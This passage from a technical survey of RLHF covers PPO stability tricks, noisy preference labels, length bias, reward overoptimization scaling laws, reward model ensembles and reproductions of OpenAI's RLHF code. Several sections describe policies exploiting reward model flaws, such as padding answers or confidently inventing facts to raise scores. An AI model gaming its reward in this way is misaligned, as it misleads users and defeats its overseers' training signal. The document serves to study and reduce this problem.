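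There is good evidence, however, that the KL penalty is not the key to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so the true reward could be measured throughout. Varying the penalty did not change how good the policy was at a given distance from its starting point. A larger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards was also larger with a penalty than without, and the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They noted that PPO's clipped objective already slows the drift, provided the implementation is well tuned.

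The two results can both be right. In a run of fixed length, a penalty that acts like early stopping will look essential, because the run without it continues past its peak. Zheng and colleagues showed that the penalty prevents collapse, but not that a penalized policy beats an unpenalized one saved at the right moment, and the gold-model experiments suggest it might not. With the penalty, a small group doesn't have to find that moment, which in AlpacaFarm's case meant saving and evaluating a series of models.

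Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tested penalty coefficients from 0.02 to 0.2 and found that larger ones slightly improved the tradeoff between reward and divergence but lowered the final reward by more. In the number-puzzle experiments, a strong penalty kept the model from learning and a weak one let performance drop, so the researchers instead restricted the policy to tokens that were likely under the reference model.

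Zheng and colleagues tried other ways of restraining the policy:

- **Measuring change from the reference model.** In PPO's clipped ratio, the team replaced the old policy's probabilities with the reference model's, as if the program were reusing very old rollouts. This caused only some late fluctuation. Together with the KL penalty it made training steadier still, but the final policy was worse.
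- **An entropy bonus.** Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi_\phi$ over the tokens the policy might choose, and rewarding it keeps the policy from becoming too certain. It has no natural stopping point short of random text, since entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. The bonus therefore needed a cap, and moving the cap by 10% made training fail. With the right settings it did no better than the KL penalty, so the team advised against it.
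- **PPO's own clipping range.** Changing $\epsilon$ made little difference, and the clip did not stabilize training the way the KL penalty did, as one would expect of a limit on single rounds.

The team judged that two other common settings mattered little. Limiting the overall size of the gradient made no clear difference. For the advantage estimate, they chose $\lambda = 0.9$ because $\lambda = 0$ was numerically unstable and $\lambda = 1$ was noisy.

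### Starting points

A reward model scores only finished answers, but the value model has to score every token, so the team doubted that a reward model was an ideal starting point for the value model. They tried starting the value model from the SFT model with a new output layer, and also tried training it alone before the first policy update.

Initializing the value model from the SFT model worked about as well as initializing it from the reward model, apart from some early instability. AlpacaFarm had found the reward model to be a much better start, but it compared the scores the policies reached, while MOSS-RLHF looked at convergence and fluctuation. Training the value model before the policy removed much of the early fluctuation, and MOSS-RLHF recommended this in place of the usual gradual warm-up of the learning rate. CarperAI had used the same method for its largest runs, and Qwen's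 developers trained their value model alone for 50 steps.

The policy's starting point mattered far more. Running PPO directly on the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, severely damaged its language ability, and its reward stayed below that of the run that began from the SFT model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning is indispensable. The trlX experiments had suggested that a large enough model could skip this stage, but they tested factual knowledge, not how well the model worked as an assistant. The MOSS-RLHF result is more relevant to building a chatbot, but it comes from one base model.

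### What went into PPO-max

PPO-max puts the surviving choices together:

1. It normalizes the reward model's scores using the history of past scores, and clips them.
2. It then subtracts the per-token KL penalty.
3. It starts the value model from the reward model and trains it alone before PPO begins.
4. It limits the overall size of the gradient and clips the value model's loss.
5. It keeps only a small buffer of rollouts, so the policy learns from recent answers.
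6. It adds ordinary language-model training on pretraining data, as InstructGPT did.

With these settings the team trained for 10,000 steps without a collapse.

The team had mostly tested PPO-max's ingredients alone or in pairs, and its combination of normalized rewards and a clipped value loss was not one of the two mixtures the team had singled out as converging. The KL penalty may provide most of the stability, with the other ingredients adding a little. Qwen's recipe is similar, with rewards normalized by a running mean, a KL penalty, early training of the value model and some pretraining data. This agreement is mild support for the recipe, though the later group may have learned from the earlier one.

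### How good the models were

For the final evaluation the team trained one PPO-max model in English and one in Chinese, and asked people to compare each with its SFT model on prompts that neither had seen in training. For English the results were:

| Prompts | Preferred PPO-max | Preferred SFT | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt, with PPO-max winning about 93% of the harmlessness comparisons and 59% of the helpfulness ones, excluding ties. The helpfulness figure is close to what trlX and OpenAssistant had achieved, so on ordinary questions PPO-max produced similar gains more reliably.

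The harmlessness result is much larger, and one of the published examples suggests why. Asked for a scam to use on old people, the SFT model proposed a fake charity and explained how to follow up with the victims, while the PPO-max model refused and gave reasons. A model that learns to refuse such requests wins nearly every comparison with one that answers them. PPO clearly taught the model to refuse, but the SFT model had never seen the preference data on harmlessness, and the team did not test whether a simpler method with the same data would have taught it too. AlpacaFarm had run that kind of comparison, though only for helpfulness.

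Length and format may account for part of the gain on helpfulness. In the published English examples, the PPO-max answers tend to be longer and to use numbered lists, features that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers favored regardless of content. GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave results close to the human ones but found a bigger improvement on helpfulness.

The team also compared its models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The English model lost 45% of comparisons before PPO and 24% after, and the Chinese model lost 37% before and 29% after. Both still trailed ChatGPT. The team acknowledged this and said it aimed to show improvement against a strong opponent, not to surpass it. Yet the team claims "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT" in the introduction, and results from one category with an automatic judge are not enough to support that.

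### The cost in knowledge, and mixing in pretraining data

PPO lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a test of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. OpenAI had seen the same problem, known as the alignment tax, with InstructGPT. Zheng and colleagues adopted OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, which recovered only part of the loss.

The report is inconsistent about whether PPO-max includes the pretraining term. Its description of PPO-max includes the term, but its C-Eval comparison treats PPO-max and PPO-ptx as different models, which implies that PPO-max lacked it. Someone rebuilding the recipe would have to check the code to decide whether to include it.

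Qwen's developers gave more practical detail about the same technique. It needed much more pretraining data than PPO data to work. Too large a weight on the pretraining term kept the policy from learning from the reward model, while too small a weight barely reduced the alignment tax. With their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect reading comprehension and common-sense knowledge, so they needed the extra term mainly for code and mathematics. Some groups could therefore do without it, saving the memory and time that pretraining batches take up in a run already short of both.

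Some variants needed fewer resources. The *Safe RLHF* (2023) project computed the extra term on its supervised fine-tuning data, which it already had. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. A larger KL penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging gave a much better balance between alignment and retained ability. Averaging also adds almost no computation, because it happens after training.

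### Stable, but how good?

Zheng and colleagues wrote in their list of limitations that they had focused more on stability than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better results. They also said the field still lacked a training-time measure that predicts how good the policy will be.

This admission matters for the ablations because the team chose each component for keeping length, perplexity and divergence from running away, and a policy that never changed would do that perfectly. The strongest constraint they tried, the KL penalty combined with probabilities fixed to the reference model, was the steadiest but produced a worse model. Stronger KL penalties also kept the reward lower. Some of the rejected components, or looser settings, might therefore have produced better policies if the run had been stopped in time. The human comparisons show that PPO-max changed the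 policy enough to be useful, but they test the whole package against the SFT model, so they don't show which components helped.

A training program that reliably finished was valuable to groups that had been killing most of their runs. Zheng, Dou and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop as *Delve into PPO: Implementation Matters for Stable RLHF*, which won the best paper award. The ablations support the title's claim about stability. However, the team believed that the reward model sets the upper limit on the policy's quality, and nothing in PPO-max raises that limit.

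## What the reward models had learned from open preference data

PPO-max kept training stable, but a stable run still optimizes for whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained two reward models for the MOSS-RLHF project. The English one started from LLaMA 7B and was trained on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, with 118,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. For the Chinese one, the team hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs and trained on 30,000 of them.

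The team then looked at the test pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from the labelers' choices. In Chinese, the answer with the higher score was notably longer than the one people preferred, and it usually contained invented facts. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, a one-sentence answer gave his birthplace and titles correctly, but a longer answer with the wrong birth date and province scored significantly higher. In English, the reward model gave low scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. When a user wanted a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the labeler preferred an answer that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently described kleicha as a porridge.

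Accuracy on held-out pairs didn't predict how well a reward model would work in PPO. It rose quickly for about 200 training steps, a fifth of the data, and then almost leveled off. A reward model stopped at that point was about as accurate as one trained on all the data, but PPO runs that used it went badly. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while PPO learns from the size of the scores. A model that scores the better answer 0.1 higher in every pair is as accurate as one that scores it 2 higher. The team also initialized the value model from the reward model, so that could be the cause instead.

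### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The Fudan group went on to ask how many of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, point out that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. To find the doubtful pairs, they trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers:

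$$\hat{\mu}(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

The team called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the ten models on average still scored the rejected answer higher, even after training on those labels.

In one such pair, about how to study efficiently, the labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The preference strength was −5.86, which under the pairwise loss corresponds to a 0.3% chance that a labeler would make this choice. Another pair, with two nearly identical follow-up questions about a running plan, had a strength of 0.0027, or about a 50% chance. A refusal to give out a singer's home address, compared with an answer that supplied one, had a strength of 9.16.

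Wang and colleagues found some independent support for the measure when they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the most negative pairs.

They also split the training set into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two weakest parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. So about 20% of the HH-RLHF pairs were harmful for training a reward model, and another 20% were close to useless. The strongest tenth wasn't the best on its own, because the training loss fell to almost zero while the model picked up surface patterns.

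### Correcting the labels

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections, alone and in combination. The simplest was to flip the labels of the pairs with negative strength. The second was label smoothing, which treats a label as only probably right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With ordinary labels, the loss always falls as the gap between the scores widens, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a gap of about 2.2, and rises if the gap widens further.

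The third correction was a margin that asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{\mu}(x,y_w,y_l)\big)$$

(The report puts $\hat{\mu}$ outside the $\sigma$, presumably a typo, since there it would be a constant with no effect on training.) In the earlier example with a gap of 0.8, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores further apart.

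On the original validation labels, the uncorrected model and the model with only a margin did best, peaking at around 4,500 steps and then declining. But those labels contain the same kind of noise as the training set. The models trained with flipped or smoothed labels were steadier and better overall on pairs that GPT-4 relabeled and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original labelers. A group that chose its reward model by accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs would therefore have chosen one that had partly learned the noise.

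The team then ran PPO without a KL penalty to see how each reward model affected the policy. With the uncorrected reward model, KL divergence rose sharply late in the run and fluctuated, and perplexity became erratic. The margin alone did not prevent this. With the three reward models that had flipped or smoothed labels, divergence rose linearly and perplexity stayed fairly steady. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the gain on helpful ones was smaller.

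The first MOSS-RLHF report had called constraints on the policy the key factor in stable PPO, but some of the instability they suppressed came from bad labels. The penalty may still be necessary with a clean reward model, because the new runs lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for PPO-max, and a steadily rising divergence will eventually take the policy outside the text that the reward model can score reliably.

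Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy for that drift. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt, which leaves PPO with less signal to train on. Their method, MetaRM, needs no new labels. Before each update of the reward model, it temporarily adjusts the weights to spread out the scores of the current policy's answers. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old preference pairs with the adjusted weights, and uses that loss to update the original weights. After three rounds of alternating this with PPO, human judges preferred the MetaRM policy to an ordinary PPO policy on 67% of helpfulness prompts and the ordinary one on 5%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness the split was 58% to 18%. The comparison used 100 prompts per category and took the best of four rounds, which somewhat favors MetaRM. In the fourth round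 the win rate over the SFT model fell.

### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues had noticed that long answers could get undeservedly high scores from their Chinese reward model. Singhal and colleagues found with their copy of StackLLaMA that a length formula could match a trained reward model. They also measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length on three datasets: Stack Exchange, 19,600 human comparisons from WebGPT, and 40,000 synthetic dialogue pairs called RLCD. The RLCD pairs came from prompting a model for good and bad answers, not from human comparisons.

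They sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward of SFT and PPO answers within each band. The average of those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the reward gain that length doesn't explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where labels favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
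| Average length in tokens, SFT to PPO | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. This estimate is rough because the PPO answers were so much longer that few length bands contained both PPO and SFT answers. Singhal and colleagues repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers much closer to their original length, and the share of the gain that length did not explain rose only to 15.1%. Stack Exchange looks better partly because the SFT answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

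The length formula did as well on the other two datasets as it had on Stack Exchange. PPO with the formula as its reward beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for PPO with a trained reward model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which favor long answers, judged the comparisons. But picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the formula's, so length alone didn't determine the judgments. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty blocked padding and repetition, and that the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

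People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues explained this by following each pair through training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, so the model learned little from them. Where the scores were far apart, the model had mostly scored the longer answer higher, whether or not people preferred it. When the team balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

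This raises a doubt about the Fudan group's label corrections. If reward models are confidently wrong mainly where people chose the shorter answer, some pairs with strongly negative preference strength may be labeled correctly but conflict with a length bias the models share. Flipping those labels would reinforce the bias. The study-tips pair looks like a real labeling error, but the kleicha pair, where the labeler preferred an honest request for details, could easily be treated as an error too. GPT-4's agreement with the ten models is some reassurance, though GPT-4 may also prefer longer answers. Singhal and colleagues didn't test HH-RLHF's human labels in these experiments, so this problem is only a possibility.

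No fix worked on every dataset. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger penalty or a deduction for length, lowered the final reward and still left answers longer than the SFT model's. Changing the reward model's training data worked better. Each added pair compared an answer to the question with an answer to a different question, which taught the model to check relevance. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly. The resulting policy beat standard PPO 58% of the time on Stack Exchange but did no better on WebGPT and lost on RLCD.

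### Scores that depend on the task

In September 2023, Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent identified another fault that pairwise accuracy can't detect. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, they sorted their preference data into 61 kinds of task and found that the reward model's average score differed markedly between them, for example between writing code and answering questions.

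The pairwise loss constrains only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the general level of the scores can differ from one prompt to the next.

A perfect value model would learn each prompt's usual score and cancel the difference between tasks. But suppose code answers average 3.0, other answers average 0.5, and an undertrained value model predicts 1.75 for everything. An average code answer then has an advantage of +1.25 and an average answer of any other kind has −1.25, so PPO reinforces the patterns of code answers in general. Peng and colleagues warned that a policy could carry these patterns over to ordinary questions because those patterns score higher. Normalizing scores with a moving average, as PPO-max does, didn't prevent instability in their runs, and a single average for all prompts can't remove a gap between tasks.

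Their advantage model predicts how much better an answer is than the current policy's expected answer to the same prompt. Its loss adds two terms to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AM}} = -\log\sigma(a_w - a_l) - \log\sigma(m - a_w) - \log\sigma(m + a_l)$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $m = 2.5$. The first term is the standard comparison. The other two penalize preferred scores far above 2.5 and rejected scores far below −2.5. Through the second term, a preferred answer that scores 1 adds 0.20 to the loss, and one that scores 5 adds 2.58.

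The advantage model's accuracy on HH-RLHF was 69.43%, barely above the ordinary reward model's 69.25%. Its calibration error, the difference between predicted and actual preference rates, was 3.48, compared with 4.70 for the ordinary model. Peng and colleagues then ran PPO on a 176B model and had GPT-4 compare the results with the SFT model on 2,623 test prompts. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 12.7% of comparisons and lost 12.6%, almost no improvement over the SFT model. The policy trained with the advantage model won 14.9% and lost 10.4%.

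The difference was larger on 1,704 prompts from the SFT test data, used to measure what the model had forgotten. There the ordinary policy won 16.9% of comparisons and lost 29.3%, while the policy trained with the advantage model won 9.7% and lost 8.4%. The advantage model mostly prevented damage, since at least three quarters of its policy's comparisons were ties. Adding supervised training on a selection of the policy's own best answers, a step called selective rehearsal, raised the win rate on the main test to 15.8%. These PPO results are hard for outsiders to check because the preference data was private.

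### More data, or a bigger reward model

Open groups also needed to know how much a larger dataset or reward model would help. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI had measured this in 2022 for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and its choices supplied the labels for proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They found that the gold score under PPO follows a simple curve:

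$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d^* \approx 2.7$, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. If $\beta$ falls to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of about 20 and the score there rises to 1.79.

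Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew. A larger reward model therefore lets PPO optimize further before quality drops. A larger policy didn't over-optimize sooner. A 6B policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2B one but gained less from optimization.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data helped, and larger models generally improved faster. Training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four epochs on the same comparisons didn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 study didn't find an explicit law for dataset size. The 2022 study's labels were free of noise, so the threshold for human comparisons is probably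 higher than 2,000.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the gold score's eventual fall to the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model may treat length as good without limit. They had seen optimized InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula predicts that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during policy optimization adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Anthropic worked this way, but most open groups had one fixed dataset.

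The curve also appears outside PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on length there too, and correcting for length in the objective didn't stop the over-optimization.

### Several reward models instead of one

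In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper alternative for groups that couldn't afford a larger reward model. They repeated the gold-model setup with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

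Suppose the five models score one answer at 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.0, and all score a second answer at 1.3. The averages are 1.64 and 1.3, so the first answer wins because one model scored it far too high. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9 and 1.3, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 0.94 and 1.3, so the second answer, on which the models agree, wins under both of these cautious rules.

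With best-of-$n$ sampling and noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75%. Plain averaging still led to over-optimization, but neither cautious rule did. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 for the same effect, which made the policy significantly worse. Open groups could therefore use reward model ensembles to rely much less on the KL penalty.

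Five frozen 7B reward models take 70 GB in half precision, compared with 14 GB for one, which is a lot to add to a run already short of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports saving memory by giving one reward model three output layers. In tests with a 1.3B policy, this model reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models.

Ensembles have a more basic limit, since they only catch errors on which their members disagree. Five models trained on the same pairs would probably all learn that longer answers win. Coste and colleagues' experiment couldn't have exposed this shared error, because their gold model was trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels, which also favor longer answers.

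### Benchmarks for reward models

The open groups of 2023 mostly tested their reward models on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where accuracy of 67 to 72% was typical. These pairs shared the noise and biases of the training data. There was no common benchmark until *RewardBench* (March 2024), which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher on chat, reasoning and safety prompts, many of them deliberately unlike the training data. It covers DPO models and models trained with the pairwise loss, which the 2023 projects used. It found limits in reasoning and in following instructions, and differences in how readily the models favor refusals.

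Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on average when the prompts were new and harder. They also found that higher benchmark scores hadn't led to matching gains in the policies trained against these models. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same disconnect in the reward model they stopped training after 200 steps.

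## Reproducing OpenAI's published results, one implementation detail at a time

A PPO run can fail even with a good reward model, because the code may contain unnoticed mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues had already shown that small implementation choices matter to PPO on other problems, and applying it to language models adds new ways to make mistakes.

Small errors do less harm in supervised fine-tuning because the training data stay the same. In PPO, the policy generates the data for its own next update, so an error in one round affects the next round's training data. The clipped ratio and the KL penalty also compare probabilities from separate passes through the models. If two passes process the same text slightly differently, the program measures a change that didn't happen and trains on it.

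Implementation mistakes rarely stop the program. In the slides for his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert says the hardest bugs are silent ones such as wrong masking, where the program ignores the wrong tokens. The loss can look normal and the reward may even rise. The best check is whether a new program matches a known result. OpenAI had published the code from its 2019 experiments on writing style and a model from its 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, which could be used for such checks. Costa Huang of Hugging Face, who had co-written a list of 37 PPO implementation details in 2022, worked on reproducing both.

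### Matching the 2019 code

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations of book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model beat the version without reinforcement learning 88% of the time on positive style and 86% on descriptive style. Those results came from a 774-million-parameter model, but OpenAI's public code works only with a 124-million-parameter one.

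Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), by Huang, Tianlin Liu and TRL's founder Leandro von Werra, describes how they rewrote this code in PyTorch, the library most researchers now use. They first had to run the original to record its learning curves. OpenAI had used an old version of TensorFlow that doesn't run on A100 GPUs, and the program needed eight older V100s with 32 GB each. Only Amazon rented such a machine, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets.

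On both style tasks, the new program's learning curves were "nearly identical" to those of OpenAI's code. This match is a strong check on the program, because an error in almost any part of it would have shifted the curves. The team did not fully reproduce the 2019 paper, though, because it used different data and a smaller model and did not have people compare the results.

Summarization, the other half of the 2019 paper, went worse. Ziegler and colleagues had produced "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from a post but skipped the irrelevant opening. Huang's team saw the reward rise but struggled to reproduce this behavior, and the sample summaries showed overfitting. A run also took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price, because the GPUs were busy only about 30% of the time. The team left summarization for later.

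### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference between the two programs was in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to PPO's clipping range) that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow and PyTorch apply this constant at different points in the calculation:

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\,\hat{m}_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+e_t}, \qquad e_t = \begin{cases}\varepsilon & \text{in TensorFlow}\\ \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t} & \text{in PyTorch}\end{cases}$$

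Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}_t$ is an average of recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, $t$ counts the updates, and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. At the first update, $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is about 0.032, so PyTorch's constant is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. After 100 updates, it is still only about a third as large as TensorFlow's.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and a weight has a gradient of $10^{-6}$. At the first update, PyTorch moves the weight by 9% of the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.3%. With a gradient of $10^{-3}$, the figures are 99% and 76%. With the same $\varepsilon$, PyTorch therefore takes much larger early steps than TensorFlow, mainly for weights with small gradients.

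To isolate the effect, Hugging Face saved the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and ran each optimizer on them. After two passes over the first batch, the policies had moved by different amounts:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
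| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the smallest GPT-2, both versions of Adam performed about equally well over a full run. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the reward and in the KL divergence from the reference model, and the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one run. This may be because a larger model spreads its gradient over more weights, so more weights have small gradients, where the two versions differ most.

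OpenAI's program had a safeguard against drift, but it worked slowly. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) could end at quite different divergences, so they let the program adjust the coefficient toward a target divergence, by at most 2% per step. Hugging Face's target for the style tasks was 6. At a divergence of 17.5, the coefficient would rise at the maximum rate but still take about 35 steps to double.

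Variation between random seeds was a problem for OpenAI's human evaluations too. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their human results because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs.

### Padding, positions and temperature

When a batch contains padding, the model has to ignore it and also number the real tokens as if it weren't there.

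Suppose the prompt "usually" is padded to three tokens and the answer is ", he would". The six slots contain "usually", two padding tokens, then ",", " he" and " would". OpenAI's code numbers them 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the answer begins at position 1, directly after the prompt. If a program counted the slots instead, the answer would begin at position 3, and its probabilities would depend on the amount of padding, which has nothing to do with the text.

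Programmers using Hugging Face's library must supply the corrected positions when calculating an answer's probabilities but not when generating the answer, because the generation function already corrects them. In a comment in their sample code, the team members warn that generation collapsed when they supplied the positions to that function too.

Temperature can cause a similar mismatch. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 favors likely tokens more than the policy's raw probabilities do. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 81% at temperature 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 also has to calculate probabilities at 0.7. In an informal test without this step, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

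Even a careful guide can get these details wrong. Hugging Face illustrates the per-token KL penalty with three tokens whose log-probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 relative to the reference model. The example multiplies these numbers by the KL coefficient and adds them to the reward, when it should subtract them. Someone who copied the line literally would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model.

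### Whitening

OpenAI's code calls normalization "whitening" and applies it to both rewards and advantages. For rewards, it adds the mean back afterwards.

TensorFlow and PyTorch differ here too, because PyTorch's default variance divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. For nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, the variance is 0.067 in TensorFlow and 0.075 in PyTorch, and the lowest reward becomes 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. OpenAI's batches for the style tasks contained 1,024 answers of 24 tokens, enough rewards to make the two results practically the same. A programmer checking a small example by hand would see the discrepancy, but it wouldn't affect the quality of a trained model.

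Whitening runs over each minibatch, and AlpacaFarm had found this unstable when minibatches were small. Hugging Face's reproduction avoided the problem by using the whole batch as a single minibatch.

### Summarization with Pythia

The 2020 project was harder to reproduce. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 6.7B model that learned only from feedback on Reddit summaries but also summarized news articles well. Labelers rated its news summaries above human-written ones of the same length. OpenAI also found that larger models benefited more from the training.

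In March 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced this trend in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by training open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters through all three stages. The SFT models learned to imitate 116,722 human summaries, the reward models made one pass over 92,858 comparisons, and PPO trained on a million answers, using each Reddit post more than eight times. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ throughout. They ran every configuration with four seeds and released the models from every run, including the failed ones.

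| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy on news articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5's choices | about 37% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

These accuracies are for held-out comparisons that are quite unlike the training data. The training comparisons cover 47 distinct pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the held-out ones cover 241. The 1B reward model did little better than chance on one batch of labels (50.8%) and reached 77.1% on another.

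Huang and colleagues could not explain why the reward models were accurate on comparisons with very low confidence ratings. The 6.9B model was right 79.5% of the time at confidence 1 and 76.5% at confidence 9, but only 58 to 59% at 4 and 6, and there are no results for 5. This is probably because the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9.

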